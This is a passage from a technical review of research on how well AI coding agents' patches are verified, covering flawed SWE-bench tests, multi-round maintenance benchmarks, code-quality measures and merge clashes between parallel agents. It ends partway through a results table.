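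The maintainers probably also missed some of the breakage. METR had restored old versions of the projects, where CI no longer worked, so the maintainers had no test results and had to spot broken code by reading. They knew that the patches had passed an automatic grader, which may have made them less suspicious. The agents got only one attempt and couldn't respond to the review, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

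### When the tests reject good patches

Some wrong patches pass (false acceptance), but the tests reject most of them. The three agents that Wang and colleagues studied made 1,500 attempts, and 623 failed the benchmark. If all 623 were wrong, and about 97 of the 877 passing patches were also wrong (the 11% estimate), the tests rejected about 86% of the wrong attempts.

The first assumption is doubtful, because tests can also fail a correct patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for extra features that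 it didn't mention.

In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. If a patch solves the problem without creating a function with that name, the import fails and so does every test in the file, including any regression tests. A correct patch can therefore look as if it broke working code.

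OpenAI chose these tasks because its model often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500. The 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark. METR found less of a problem when maintainers reviewed patches that the grader had rejected. They found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues. The two results may still be consistent, because METR didn't pick those patches at random and, with only 27 issues, the true share could be close to a fifth.

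These flaws also favour models trained on the developer's patch, which can pass by recalling it even when a sensible alternative would fail. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's later history.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4%). In a separate review, with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The faults included overly strict tests and tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The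 engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review.

The true share of weak tests may well be higher, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. When a weak test passes an incorrect patch, there is no failure to examine.

### Telling a fault from a different choice

Yao and colleagues try to find false acceptances without punishing patches merely for differing from the developer's. They compare three sets of behaviour: what the tests check, what the task requires, and what the developer's solution does. In a well-made task, each set contains the one before:

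B(tests) ⊆ B(task) ⊆ B(developer's solution)

The tests miss faults in behavior that the task requires but they don't check. The developer's patch also reflects incidental choices that the task doesn't require. PatchDiff picks up both the missed faults and these choices, which helps explain why Wang and colleagues could not decide on 51 of their 77 cases. The flawed tasks in OpenAI's audit often have tests that check things the task does not require.

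TestJack, which Yao and colleagues built, examines each passing patch separately. An AI agent breaks the task description into requirements, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes tests for them. A test counts against the patch only if it checks a real requirement, passes on the developer's solution, and fails on the patch. A second agent decides whether the requirement is real by reading the task description and may not infer requirements from the developer's code.

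| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Rejected by TestJack | Resolve rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| All five | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% → 33.2% |

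The overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which accounts for four in five rejections. DeepSWE's high rate is surprising because its tests were written from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that benchmarks inherit from pull requests. Its tasks are longer, though, which leaves more requirements to miss.

On SWE-bench Verified, TestJack rejected 7.6% of passing patches, while SWE-ABS rejected 19.8%. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models, but they also applied different standards. SWE-ABS bases its tests on the developer's patch, which risks rejecting valid alternatives. Wu and colleagues point out that SWE-ABS had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks before its main evaluation because those tests were tied to details of the developer's patch.

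Some disputes remain even under TestJack's stricter standard. One DeepSWE task is to add alerts to a monitoring program, which should report a recovery after a set number of successful checks. In a test that required two successes, the developer's code reset its counter before sending the report, so it reported a count of 0, while all seven agent patches reported 2. The task description allows either count.

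As a rule of thumb, TestJack counts an unmet requirement as a fault in the description, not the patch, if the description doesn't state the requirement and more than half of the models fail to meet it.

People often don't bother to say that existing features should keep working, and if most models overlook the same distant caller, this rule for measuring regressions could excuse all of them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may share a misreading or skip a requirement they understood.

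Writing a test suite that accepts correct patches and rejects incorrect ones is hard. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, which checks generated test suites against many patches for each of 619 tasks. The best suites distinguished the original buggy code from the developer's fix on 59.3% of tasks, but they accepted every patch labelled correct and rejected every patch labelled incorrect on only 9.2%. Some of those labels are probably wrong, because they come from the source benchmarks' own tests.

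False rejections also do practical harm. In another study that Wu and colleagues cite, researchers applied a filter called PATCH-SIM to the output of ten older repair tools. The filter threw out good patches along with bad ones, so the number of cases in which a tool's first choice was correct fell from 176 to 127.

### Tests the agent sees and tests held back

How much a passed test proves also depends on whether the agent could use it while working. Wu and colleagues distinguish tests that influence the choice of patch from tests held back until that choice is final. A test can influence the choice even if its code is hidden. This happens when an agent learns only that its patch failed and tries again until it passes, or when someone generates ten patches and submits the one that does best on the hidden tests.

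In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, passing the generated tests became a less reliable sign of a good patch after the models had used those tests to revise their work. Among the patches that passed, the share that failed the withheld tests rose from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o.

A regression test that the agent can see can stop it from breaking something, but can't also serve as independent evidence that the finished patch is sound. Hiding the test from the agent doesn't guarantee independence either, if the same model wrote both the patch and the test, or saw the developer's solution in training.

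PatchDiff, UTBoost, SWE-ABS and TestJack all use the developer's finished patch to help decide what the program should do. This limits their use outside benchmarks, because an open issue doesn't have a finished patch yet. Teams that use agents on new work have to rely on written requirements, existing tests, human review and, for regressions, recorded outputs from the old program.

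## What happens when agents keep changing the same codebase?

Most of the benchmarks described so far grade a patch and then discard it. The next task starts from code that developers wrote, so a fault the tests missed doesn't affect later tasks. In a real project the patch stays, and the next change builds on it.

In the shop example, the agent's new `find_price` made `ships_free` return `False` for every item, and no test covered it. Suppose the next request is for a "ships free" label on product pages. An agent starting from the developers' code could add the label with a few lines that call `ships_free`, but on the patched code those lines would never show it. One-shot grading doesn't detect this problem because it never runs the second task on top of the first patch.

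A brittle design can also pass the same tests as a flexible one. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that searches source files. The first request covers only Python files, so an agent can hard-code `*.py` in the search loop and pass every test. The second request adds JavaScript and C++, and an agent that did so has to restructure the loop before it can start on the new feature.

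### Up to twenty rounds on one codebase

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, built 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. Each task pairs an old version of a codebase with a target version that its developers reached later, on average after 233 days and 71 commits. The agents have to change the old version until it passes the target version's tests. Two agents, normally running the same model, share the work:

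1. An external program runs the tests on the current code and lists the ones that fail.
2. The "architect" agent reads the failures and the code, and writes down up to five requirements in plain language.
3. The "programmer" agent edits the code to meet them.
4. The cycle starts again from the edited code, for at most 20 rounds.

In an ordinary benchmark, the requirement depends only on the starting code c₀ and the target code c*. Here, each round's requirements also depend on cᵢ, the agents' code so far, so earlier mistakes affect later requirements. Both agents, the architect and the programmer, may read the tests, but their instructions forbid running them. A programmer that breaks something therefore finds out only if the architect includes it in the next requirements.

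To score a version c, Chen and colleagues count the tests it passes, n(c), and calculate the "normalized change":

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c*) − n(c₀)) if n(c) ≥ n(c₀)

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀) if n(c) < n(c₀)

A score of 1 means the agents have closed the whole gap to the target, and −1 means every test that used to pass now fails.

Suppose the starting codebase passes 80 tests and the goal is to pass 100. An agent fixes 18 tests and breaks 3, so its version passes 95 and scores (95 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0.75. An agent that fixes 15 and breaks none also scores 0.75. The score doesn't show that the first agent broke three features, which their users would notice.

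The formula also gives only a small penalty to code that ends up worse than it started. With the same numbers, a net gain of 8 tests scores 0.4, but a net loss of 8 scores only −0.1, because the formula divides gains by 20 and losses by 80.

EvoScore combines the scores from N rounds into a weighted average:

e = (γ¹a(c₁) + γ²a(c₂) + … + γᴺa(c_N)) / (γ¹ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

With γ = 1, all rounds count equally. A larger γ gives more weight to later rounds, when the agents have to build on their earlier decisions. Suppose one agent scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 over three rounds, and another scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Both get 0.6 overall with γ = 1, but with γ = 2 the first gets 0.51 and the second gets 0.69.

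EvoScore has the same problem as net counts, so Chen and colleagues also report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which the agents break no passing test in any round. The rate was below 0.25 for most of the 20 models and above 0.5 for only two, both versions of Claude Opus.

Even a small risk of regression in each round can produce a rate that low. If each round had an independent 7% chance of breaking something, only 23% of 20-round tasks would finish without a regression. With eight rounds per task, 56% would. Stronger models tended to finish in fewer rounds, so part of their lead may come from having fewer chances to break anything. A task also counts as having a regression if the agent breaks a test in one round and repairs it in the next.

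Chen and colleagues conclude that regressions become more frequent in later rounds, while each one affects fewer tests. They suggest that the agents deal with the easy requirements early and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. The evidence for both trends is weak. Regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models and smaller for 11, and you would expect about 10 in each case if the round made no difference.

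### Scoring new and old behaviour separately

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, avoid the net count by giving separate scores for new and old behaviour. Their benchmark, which came out in March 2026 and also goes by the name EvoClaw, groups the commits of seven open-source projects into 98 "milestones", each a coherent piece of new functionality. A milestone becomes available once the agent has finished the ones it depends on. The average milestone has about 17 target tests and 6,218 regression tests. For each one:

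recall = tests fixed / tests that needed fixing

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that fixes 15 of 17 target tests and breaks 30 others gets a recall of 88%, a precision of 35% and a score of 50%. Those 30 tests are less than 0.5% of the regression tests, so the test-level regression rate would look excellent. Precision is much worse because it compares the broken tests with the fixed ones instead of with the whole test suite.

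Leading models scored over 80% when each milestone started from the developers' code, but the best score was 38.03% when models had to keep building on their own code. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved that score in the OpenHands agent framework. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. No setup fully resolved more than 13.37% of the milestones.

Deng and colleagues also tracked cumulative recall and precision through each run. Recall grew almost in a straight line, so the agents kept adding new functions at a fairly steady pace. Precision flattened out, but the agents weren't necessarily breaking more and more new things. They mostly failed to repair old damage, which accumulated. In the runs of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a growing share of the later failures came from faults in earlier milestones or from tests that could no longer run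 at all.

Inherited code isn't the only possible cause of the fall from 80% to 38%, though. In the continuous runs, the agent also worked through a long series of milestones in a single context, which its software repeatedly summarised or trimmed to make room. Losing details of the project this way could lower the score even if the code were fine.

*SWE-CHAIN* (2026) removes that complication by starting a new session at every step. Each step upgrades a Python package to its next release, and the benchmark has 155 upgrades in 12 chains. SWE-EVO, an earlier benchmark, also uses release upgrades but scores each one in isolation. SWE-CHAIN's precision metric counts a broken test only at the step where it goes from passing to failing, so earlier breakage isn't counted again at later steps.

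Nine combinations of model and agent software passed an average of 44.8% of the upgrade tests, with a precision of 65.4%, meaning they broke roughly one previously passing test for every two upgrade tests they passed. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 60.8% of upgrade tests with a precision of 80.6%.

These results include one repair attempt, which the agent gets if its code fails to load or the tests can't start. Without it, average precision was only 54.0%, and 39.7% of upgrade tests passed. Much of the measured damage was therefore crude, like the renamed `find_price` that stops `cart.py` from loading, and the agent needed only an error message to fix it.

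The wording of the request made an even bigger difference. On one chain, a series of releases of the testing tool pytest, *SWE-CHAIN* compares several levels of detail:

| Model | What the agent received | Upgrade tests passing | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Problem statement only | 62.6% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Plus expected behaviour and constraints | 66.1% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Problem statement only | 44.5% | 9.5% |
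| GPT-5.5 | Plus expected behaviour and constraints | 53.4% | 92.1% |

At a precision of 7.8%, about 12 old tests break for every upgrade test that passes. The extra detail barely changed how much of the upgrade Opus 4.7 completed, but it prevented most of the damage. This result comes from a single chain, and one fault in shared code can break hundreds of tests, so I don't expect jumps of this size everywhere. Still, people often write requests without saying what should stay the same, and agents may do much more damage as a result.

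### Is messy code to blame?

A common explanation for why agents struggle over long runs is that their messy code makes each later change harder. *SlopCodeBench* measures the mess directly. Its latest version has 36 problems with 196 steps in total. The agent starts with an empty folder and extends its own program at each step, in a new session and without seeing the tests.

No agent solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 passed every test, including those from earlier steps, on 14.8% of steps, and passed all the tests for the current step on 28.1%. The difference includes tests for requirements the agent never met, which also fail at every later step, so it isn't a regression rate.

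Orlanski and colleagues track two signs of mess. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. "Erosion" is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. For a function f, they calculate

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

where CC, the cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the total mass of the functions with a CC above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions.

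Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps, as the model kept adding nearly identical branches instead of writing a helper function. On average, the agents' code had an erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 Python repositories on GitHub, and a verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.19.

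The agents' code also got worse faster than code in human repositories, but this comparison is shaky because a step in *SlopCodeBench* adds a whole feature, while a human commit may fix a single line.

Orlanski and colleagues then told the agents to avoid these habits. For GPT-5.5, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of steps on which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 10.7% to 9.2%, and for GPT-5.3-Codex it stayed at 11.2%. With 196 steps, these drops could be noise. But if messy code were the main cause of later failures, much cleaner code should have raised the share at least a little, and it didn't rise for any of these models.

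SWE-CI also found that all 20 models did worse than the human developers on a "maintainability index", which is partly based on complexity, although 15 of them did better on Pylint's style checks. Neither result shows that the code was harder to change.

### Building on agents' code and on people's code

To find out whether agents' code really is harder to build on, researchers have to give an agent the same task twice, once on top of human code and once on top of an agent's. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did this with a framework called CodeThread. They drew on 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. For each task, they:

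1. deleted the bodies of the functions that the first step would cover, keeping the names and parameters;
2. had an agent write those functions again;
3. kept the result only if it passed all the regression tests and still failed all the target tests, so that the original issue remained unsolved;
4. had the same model resolve the original issue, once on the agent's version and once on the developers'.

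The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on four benchmarks, giving 16 comparisons. The resolve rate was lower on agents' code in 12 of them, higher in 3 and equal in 1. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Some of the gaps are weak evidence on their own. For example, GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on the FeatBench benchmark is a difference of two tasks, because only 16 tasks were shared.

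The overall pattern is stronger evidence. In 454 cases, the outcome depended on whose code the model started from, and in 64.3% of these it succeeded only on the human code. If authorship made no difference, that share should have been about 50%.

Patel and colleagues then tested whether the complexity or length of the code predicted which version would succeed. They compared the agents' first-step code with the developers' on two measures of each, and none of the four predicted success. When they compared the second patches on the same measures, only one measure of length did. The human-code version was more likely to be the successful one when the patch on the agent's code was longer.

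The clearest warning sign in the first-step code was a change in how it checked its inputs or handled errors. Such a change raised the odds that only the human-code version succeeded by a factor of 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). In the shop example, an agent might rewrite the original `find_price` like this:

```python
def find_price(item):
    return PRICES.get(item)
```

The original raises a `KeyError` for an unknown item, while the rewrite returns `None`. Tests that only look up known items pass with both versions. If the next request is to show an error message for unknown items, code that catches a `KeyError` works with the original but not with the rewrite.

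This is a regression that no test covers, so it is a problem with the code's behaviour rather than its tidiness. However, it explains only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues had a language model trace the failures on agents' code that contained such a change, and it linked the failing test to the change in only about a fifth of cases.

CodeThread's filter removes any first step that fails a regression test. Agents in real use have no such filter, and their unfinished or broken work stays in the codebase. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* keeps that work in the codebase for later tasks. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python repositories. The agent does each second and third task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. Every task gets a new session, and the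 agent never sees the tests used to grade it.

The researchers tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. All ten combinations solved fewer new tasks when working on their own code, by 5.6 points on average. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this gap, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the own-code run scored 1.8 points higher.

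The gap is larger if a success also requires every earlier test to pass:

| Later tasks | Number | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Agent's code already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Agent's code passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
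| As above, without tasks already solved or impossible to check | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

About two-thirds of the agents' starting points (1,349 of 1,996) already failed an earlier test. Where the earlier tests passed, the gap is indistinguishable from zero.

Part of the gap in the second row is automatic, since an old failure counts against the new task unless the agent repairs it. But on the same 1,349 tasks, agents also passed the new task's own tests 7.6 points less often. In one case, an agent had to add a function that let `unidiff`, a library that reads lists of code changes, take its input as a string. The function lost the line endings when it split the string into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The agent's next task was to let another part of the library accept strings. It solved this when working on the developers' code, but on its own code it copied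 the faulty splitting and failed again.

The two-thirds figure is not a regression rate. Across the ten combinations, agents solved only about 43% of the first tasks, so more than half of the second tasks started from code with a failing test because the earlier work was wrong or unfinished. The agents also couldn't see the failing tests. In a real project, the tests for earlier work would normally be in the repository, and an agent that ran them would have a much better chance of fixing the code.

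Like CodeThread, *SWE-Maintain* found that standard measures of code quality don't explain the failures. Among the tasks where the earlier tests passed, the researchers checked six properties of the agent's earlier changes, including their size, their complexity and how much other code depended on them. None predicted which tasks an agent would fail on its own code but solve on the developers'. Agents did better on their own code when their earlier edits had touched the functions that the next task needed.

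CodeThread still finds a gap once the earlier tests pass, but SWE-Maintain doesn't. Both findings may be right. CodeThread used older models and mostly larger projects, and its biggest average drop was on refactoring. The median project in SWE-Maintain has only 1,744 lines of Python, and the median developer patch changes 17 lines, so hidden differences are less likely to matter.

CodeThread's filter may also add to its gap because it discards any rewrite that happens to solve part of the original issue, and those could be some of the agents' best work. SWE-Maintain's result is less precise on the new task's own tests alone. The estimate there is −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a small disadvantage remains possible.

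Edits that pass the tests for earlier tasks can still cause failures in later ones. The `CronTab` edits described above passed the tests for two tasks in a row before they caused failures in the third.

### Do newer models do better?

Mostly, yes. Chen and colleagues found that newer models from the same company always got a higher EvoScore, with especially large gains among models released in 2026. The results from SWE-Milestone and SWE-CHAIN show whether the improvement extends to preserving old behaviour:

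| Benchmark | Models compared | New behaviour (recall or upgrade tests passing) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone | Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 40.8% → 56.3% | 28.0% → 37.8% |
| SWE-Milestone | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.8% → 49.7% | 20.9% → 27.8% |
| SWE-Milestone | Gemini 3 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 32.7% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 21.6% |
| SWE-CHAIN | Claude Opus 4.6 → 4.7 | 44.3% → 60.8% | 64.9% → 80.6% |
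| SWE-CHAIN | GPT-5.3-Codex → GPT-5.4 | 51.8% → 47.5% | 76.3% → 72.2% |
| SWE-CHAIN | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 47.5% → 57.5% | 72.2% → 80.1% |

Each row compares models running in their own company's agent software. The precision figures from the two benchmarks aren't comparable because the benchmarks treat earlier damage differently.

The two Claude upgrades improved both measures by a wide margin. Gemini 3.1 Pro added more new behaviour than its predecessor but had lower precision. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex, as it did on TensorBench. Because the two benchmarks use different tasks, the repeated drop makes it more likely that the decline is real.

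The newest models in these comparisons are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. SWE-Maintain includes the later GPT-5.6-Luna but no older OpenAI model to compare it with. Newer models haven't solved the problem, since Claude Opus 5.5 still caused regressions in BOBA.

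## Why do parts that each pass their own tests fail when joined?

An agent that builds on earlier work can at least read the code it starts from, but two agents working at the same time can't read each other's changes. Each edits and tests its own copy of the same starting version, so neither has tested the program that results when someone merges their edits.

### What can go wrong in a merge

Merge conflicts are easy to notice because Git, a version control tool, reports them. It does so when two agents edit the same lines, when one deletes a file the other has edited, or when both create different files with the same name. Someone then has to spend time resolving the conflict.

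Edits in different places can clash without warning. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (Santos de Jesus, Bonifácio and colleagues, 2023) points out that one unchanged line between two edits can be enough for a clean merge. Say one agent renames `find_price` to `price_of` and updates every caller in its copy, while a second agent adds `receipt.py`, which imports `find_price`. The patches merge cleanly, but the program crashes as soon as anything imports `receipt.py`. A changed parameter or data shape has the same effect, as with the tuples and dictionaries in `load_orders` and `count_items`. In a language like Java, the compiler rejects a call to a function that no longer exists, but Python has no such check, so the fault stays hidden until a test or a user runs that line.

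The names and data shapes can also match while the two parts make different assumptions about shared state. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example that would fit the shop program well:

```python
# first agent: remember each price after the first lookup
cache = {}

def get_price(item):
    if item not in cache:
        cache[item] = db[item]
    return cache[item]

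def update_price(item, price):
    db[item] = price
    cache.pop(item, None)    # forget the old price

# second agent: change many prices at once
def bulk_update(prices):
    db.update(prices)
```

The second agent's tests pass because `get_price` still reads straight from the database in its copy, and the first agent's pass because every price change in its copy goes through `update_price`. The merged program runs without crashing, but `bulk_update` changes the database and not the cache, so customers keep seeing the old price.

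Two edits can conflict even if both only delete code. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) describes a method that made two calls to clean up spaces. Two developers each deleted a different call as redundant, so the merged method no longer cleaned up spaces.

Santos de Jesus and colleagues use an older definition that covers all these cases. Two changes interfere if the merged program loses the new behaviour of either change, or loses old behaviour that neither change altered. Interference isn't always a fault, because a developer may want one change to override the other. A tool can look for interference, but it can't determine whether the interference is unwanted.

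### How often do separate patches clash?

Human programmers have the same problem. In *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*, Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2013) replayed past merges from open-source projects. In the three projects with usable test suites, 16% of merges had a textual conflict, 1% merged cleanly but failed to build, and 6% built but failed their tests. About a third of the conflicts therefore appeared only when the merged code was built or tested.

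Most of the data on agents covers only textual conflicts. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) merged pairs of agents' pull requests from the AIDev dataset with each other, using pairs that were open in the same repository at the same time. Conflicts occurred in 119 of 601 pairs (19.8%) from a single agent product, such as two from Codex, and in 48 of 115 pairs (41.7%) from two different products. The two groups come from different repositories, so the gap may have more to do with the projects than with the agents. The lower rate is more typical because nearly all simultaneous pairs in the dataset come from a single product.

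In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) merged 107,026 agents' pull requests separately into their target branches and found conflicts in 27.67% of them. They left out pull requests that projects had already merged, so the rate for all agents' pull requests is probably lower.

Faults that survive a clean merge are harder to count. Xia and colleagues run the same tests on patch A alone, on patch B alone, and on both together. If F_A, F_B and F_AB are the sets of tests that fail in each case, then

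interference = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

which is the number of tests that fail only when the patches are combined. Their first attempt at this went wrong. They had run each patch alone on its own task's tests but the merged code on both tasks' tests. If patch B broke one of task A's tests all by itself, the failure appeared only in the merged run and looked like a clash. After they fixed this and discarded the agents' edits to test files, only one of 834 runs on 417 pairs of real Django tasks showed interference.

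Agents' patches may clash more often than this result suggests, because all the tasks came from pull requests that had been through review, and Xia and colleagues kept only pairs whose human patches merged without a conflict. They then tested the opposite extreme by scripting a breaking change to one of 12 Django helper functions, such as renaming it, and having GPT-5.5 write code that used the helper without seeing the change. The merged code failed in 105 of 108 runs, unsurprisingly, since the agent could only call the helper in its old form. The true frequency of clashes is somewhere between these extremes. Measuring it would require records of what parallel agents wrote before anyone reviewed or repaired their code.

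### Splitting one class between two agents

Experiments that create mismatches on purpose can help explain what causes them, though they can't show how common they are. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents write different methods of the same Python class, which bundles data with the functions (methods) that use it. If one agent's methods store students in a list and the other's look them up in a dictionary, the finished class won't work.

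The experiment used 51 classes from an existing benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Two agents wrote alternate methods of each class. To make clashes likely, Chacón Sartori told one agent always to store data in lists and the other always to use dictionaries. A program then pasted their methods into one class and ran the benchmark's tests. For comparison, a single agent wrote each class alone, without either instruction.

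Chacón Sartori also varied how much the agents knew about the class. The figures are the average share of tests passed, not the share of classes that worked completely.

| Description of the class | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full text with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full text without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Short text that doesn't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
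| Method names and parameters only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Removing detail lowered the pair's score by 33.6 percentage points and the single agent's by 32.8, so much of the harm from a vague description is unrelated to coordination. An agent that sees only the name `get_top_student` has to guess what to return, with or without a partner. The gap between one agent and two was about 30 to 35 points at every level of detail, even with a full description. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, showed a similar average gap over three runs.

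The comparison was uneven, though. The single agent could see the constructor, which contains lines like `self.students = {}` and so gives away the right data structure. The two agents couldn't see it and had to write their own. In a follow-up with 50 classes, Chacón Sartori tested every combination:

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

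These are averages over all four levels of description. Showing the pair the constructor closed about half of the original gap, leaving 15.7 points. Chacón Sartori takes this remainder as evidence that writing code independently is difficult in itself, not just because of the imposed habits. But the agents in every two-agent run were still told to prefer lists and dictionaries, while the single agent never was. No run tested two agents without imposed habits, so it is unknown how much of the remaining gap would persist without them. The pair also ran with a more random sampling setting than the single agent.

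The experiment scored only the merged classes, so it doesn't show how many of the halves were correct on their own. In one published example, the class keeps student records, and its description lists the method `add_student(name, grade, major)`. The list-preferring agent wrote `add_student(student_id, name)` instead, which would fail the tests whatever its partner did.

Chacón Sartori then tested whether another agent could repair the damage. Two agents with opposed habits each wrote half of a class from only method names and parameters, and a merging agent combined the halves. Some merging agents also got a report from a program that lists conflicts between the halves, such as a field that one half sets up as a list and the other as a dictionary.

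| What the merging agent received with the two halves | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Method names and parameters | 52.7% |
| Method names and parameters, plus a conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full description | 88.9% |
| Full description, plus a conflict report | 82.3% |

The conflict reports did not help, probably because they identify a disagreement but not which side is right. In the student records example, the merged class passed 14 of 31 tests without the report and 2 with it.

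The full description brought the result up to the level of a single agent working alone (88.3% in this test). That may not be much of a repair, because an agent with the full description can write the whole class from scratch, and the scores don't show whether it used the two halves. The baseline was also oddly low. Pasting the halves together passed no tests here, compared with 24.6% for the same level of description in the main experiment.

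### Two requirements in one codebase

ParallACT, a benchmark of paired coding tasks, avoids several of these problems. It uses real codebases and newer models, imposes no habits on the agents, and tests their patches both separately and combined. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues designed it for cases where two programmers, unaware of each other, give separate requests to separate agents (*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, 2026).

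Each of its 155 tasks has two requirements. Requirement A comes from SWE-bench Pro, and requirement B is a new request that involves the same code. The researchers wrote 27 tasks by hand and reviewed the other 128, which GPT-5.6 Sol generated.

In the 85 "contradictory" tasks, both requirements involve changing the same piece of code. One program can always satisfy both, so the label is a little misleading. One task concerns `isidentifier`, a function in the automation tool Ansible that checks whether a name is valid. Requirement A is to make the rules stricter, for example by rejecting `True` and non-English letters. Requirement B is to add an option to accept dotted names like `foo.bar`. A patch for A rewrites the body of the function, while a patch for B adds a parameter and a few lines to the old body. A joint solution needs both the new rules and the new parameter.

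In the 70 "complementary" tasks, one part produces something that the other part uses. In the security scanner Vuls, for instance, requirement A is to recognise a FortiSwitch network device, and requirement B is to use that result to choose the right software to list for it. An integration test checks the complete list.

The researchers checked every contradictory task with reference patches, which are known correct solutions:

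1. The original code fails the tests for both requirements.
2. Each reference patch passes its own tests when applied alone.
3. Applying one reference patch after the other fails the combined tests.
4. Merging the two with Git also fails the combined tests.
5. A separate solution, written for both requirements together, passes.

For a complementary task, each reference patch has to fail the integration test alone, and the two together have to pass.

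ParallACT is useful for studying clashes but not for estimating how often they happen, because steps 3 and 4 admit a contradictory task only if its reference patches clash. Low scores for agents that work separately are therefore partly a result of how the tasks were selected.

### Parallel agents against a single agent

The simplest setting gives both requirements to one agent. In the parallel settings, each agent gets one requirement and its own copy of the code. Mediratta and colleagues then merge the patches under each of three rules taken from *CooperBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark of agents working as a team. One rule applies both sets of edits together, one uses Git and counts any conflict as a failure, and one has a small language model resolve the conflicts. A run succeeds if any of the three merged results passes the tests for both requirements or, in a complementary task, the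 integration test.

Claude Opus 4.8 ran on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. The open-weight models GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash Next ran on all 155 tasks, each in both Claude Code and Codex. The last two columns show averages over the six open-weight setups.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
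|---|---|---|---|---|
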